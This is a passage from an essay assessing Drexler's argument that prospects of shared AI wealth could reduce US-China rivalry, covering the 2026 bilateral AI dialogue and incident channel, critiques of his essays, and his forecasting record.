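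A three-part message is hard to pass on intact. Drexler himself writes that complex ideas that spread casually "almost always round to false" as they lose their qualifications. The promise of enormous wealth is probably the part people will remember. AI companies already repeat it to investors, and they don't need to mention a treaty when they do.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Official contacts have become more regular. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and China's State Council wrote "AI". These matching public statements are a small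 step towards common knowledge, at least about the need to talk.

Trump and Xi seem less united about the danger. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. Trump also said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

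In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgment in command. The next meeting was due at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. A day before the summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

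Drexler could count an exchange about "risks and benefits" as a start, but discussing benefits falls far short of agreeing to divide them. The incident channel would help even governments that intended to keep racing, much as the Cold War hotline did.

Unofficial contacts are older. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. They have issued joint statements on limits that AI systems should not cross. Like Pugwash, these meetings are concerned with shared danger, and the division of wealth has not been their main subject.

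### How readers have received Drexler

Drexler is well placed to reach the analysts he has in mind, since he has a post at RAND Europe and advises the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by someone who has read him for more than ten years, calls his approach "strategic judo" because he tries to change the situation so that powerful people will pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. But even this admiring guide warns that his essays are abstract and dense, and that they say little about how wealth might become concentrated or how a world with such capabilities could go badly wrong.

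Some readers were much harsher about *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Drexler made by editing Claude's summary of his series. In the comments on the guide's LessWrong version, one called it vague and said it seemed AI-written, and another said that Drexler ignores important questions even when people raise them with him. The guide's author then changed the advice on where to begin. These were only a few people on one forum, but they were already interested in the subject, and a busy official would probably be less patient.

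Another critique, *AI optimization not options or optimism*, accepts much of Drexler's outlook but not his strategy. It argues that controlling ever more capable systems from outside will eventually fail unless their goals are also safe. It favours an international treaty to pause development first, and puts making sure that there will be gains ahead of persuading rivals to share them.

Critics also point to Drexler's past forecasts. In 1995 he was one of seven futurists who made predictions for the next 30 years, and a later evaluation ranked him last. He had expected that by now we would have machines that build products molecule by molecule and be able to revive people frozen after death. His defenders reply that in 1986 he foresaw a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, and that he now mostly writes about what is possible, not when it will happen. That is a fair defence of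 his engineering, but his argument about conflict also depends on timing. It works only if rulers expect the thousandfold rise within the period they plan for, and his record gives them little reason to trust him on when it will come.
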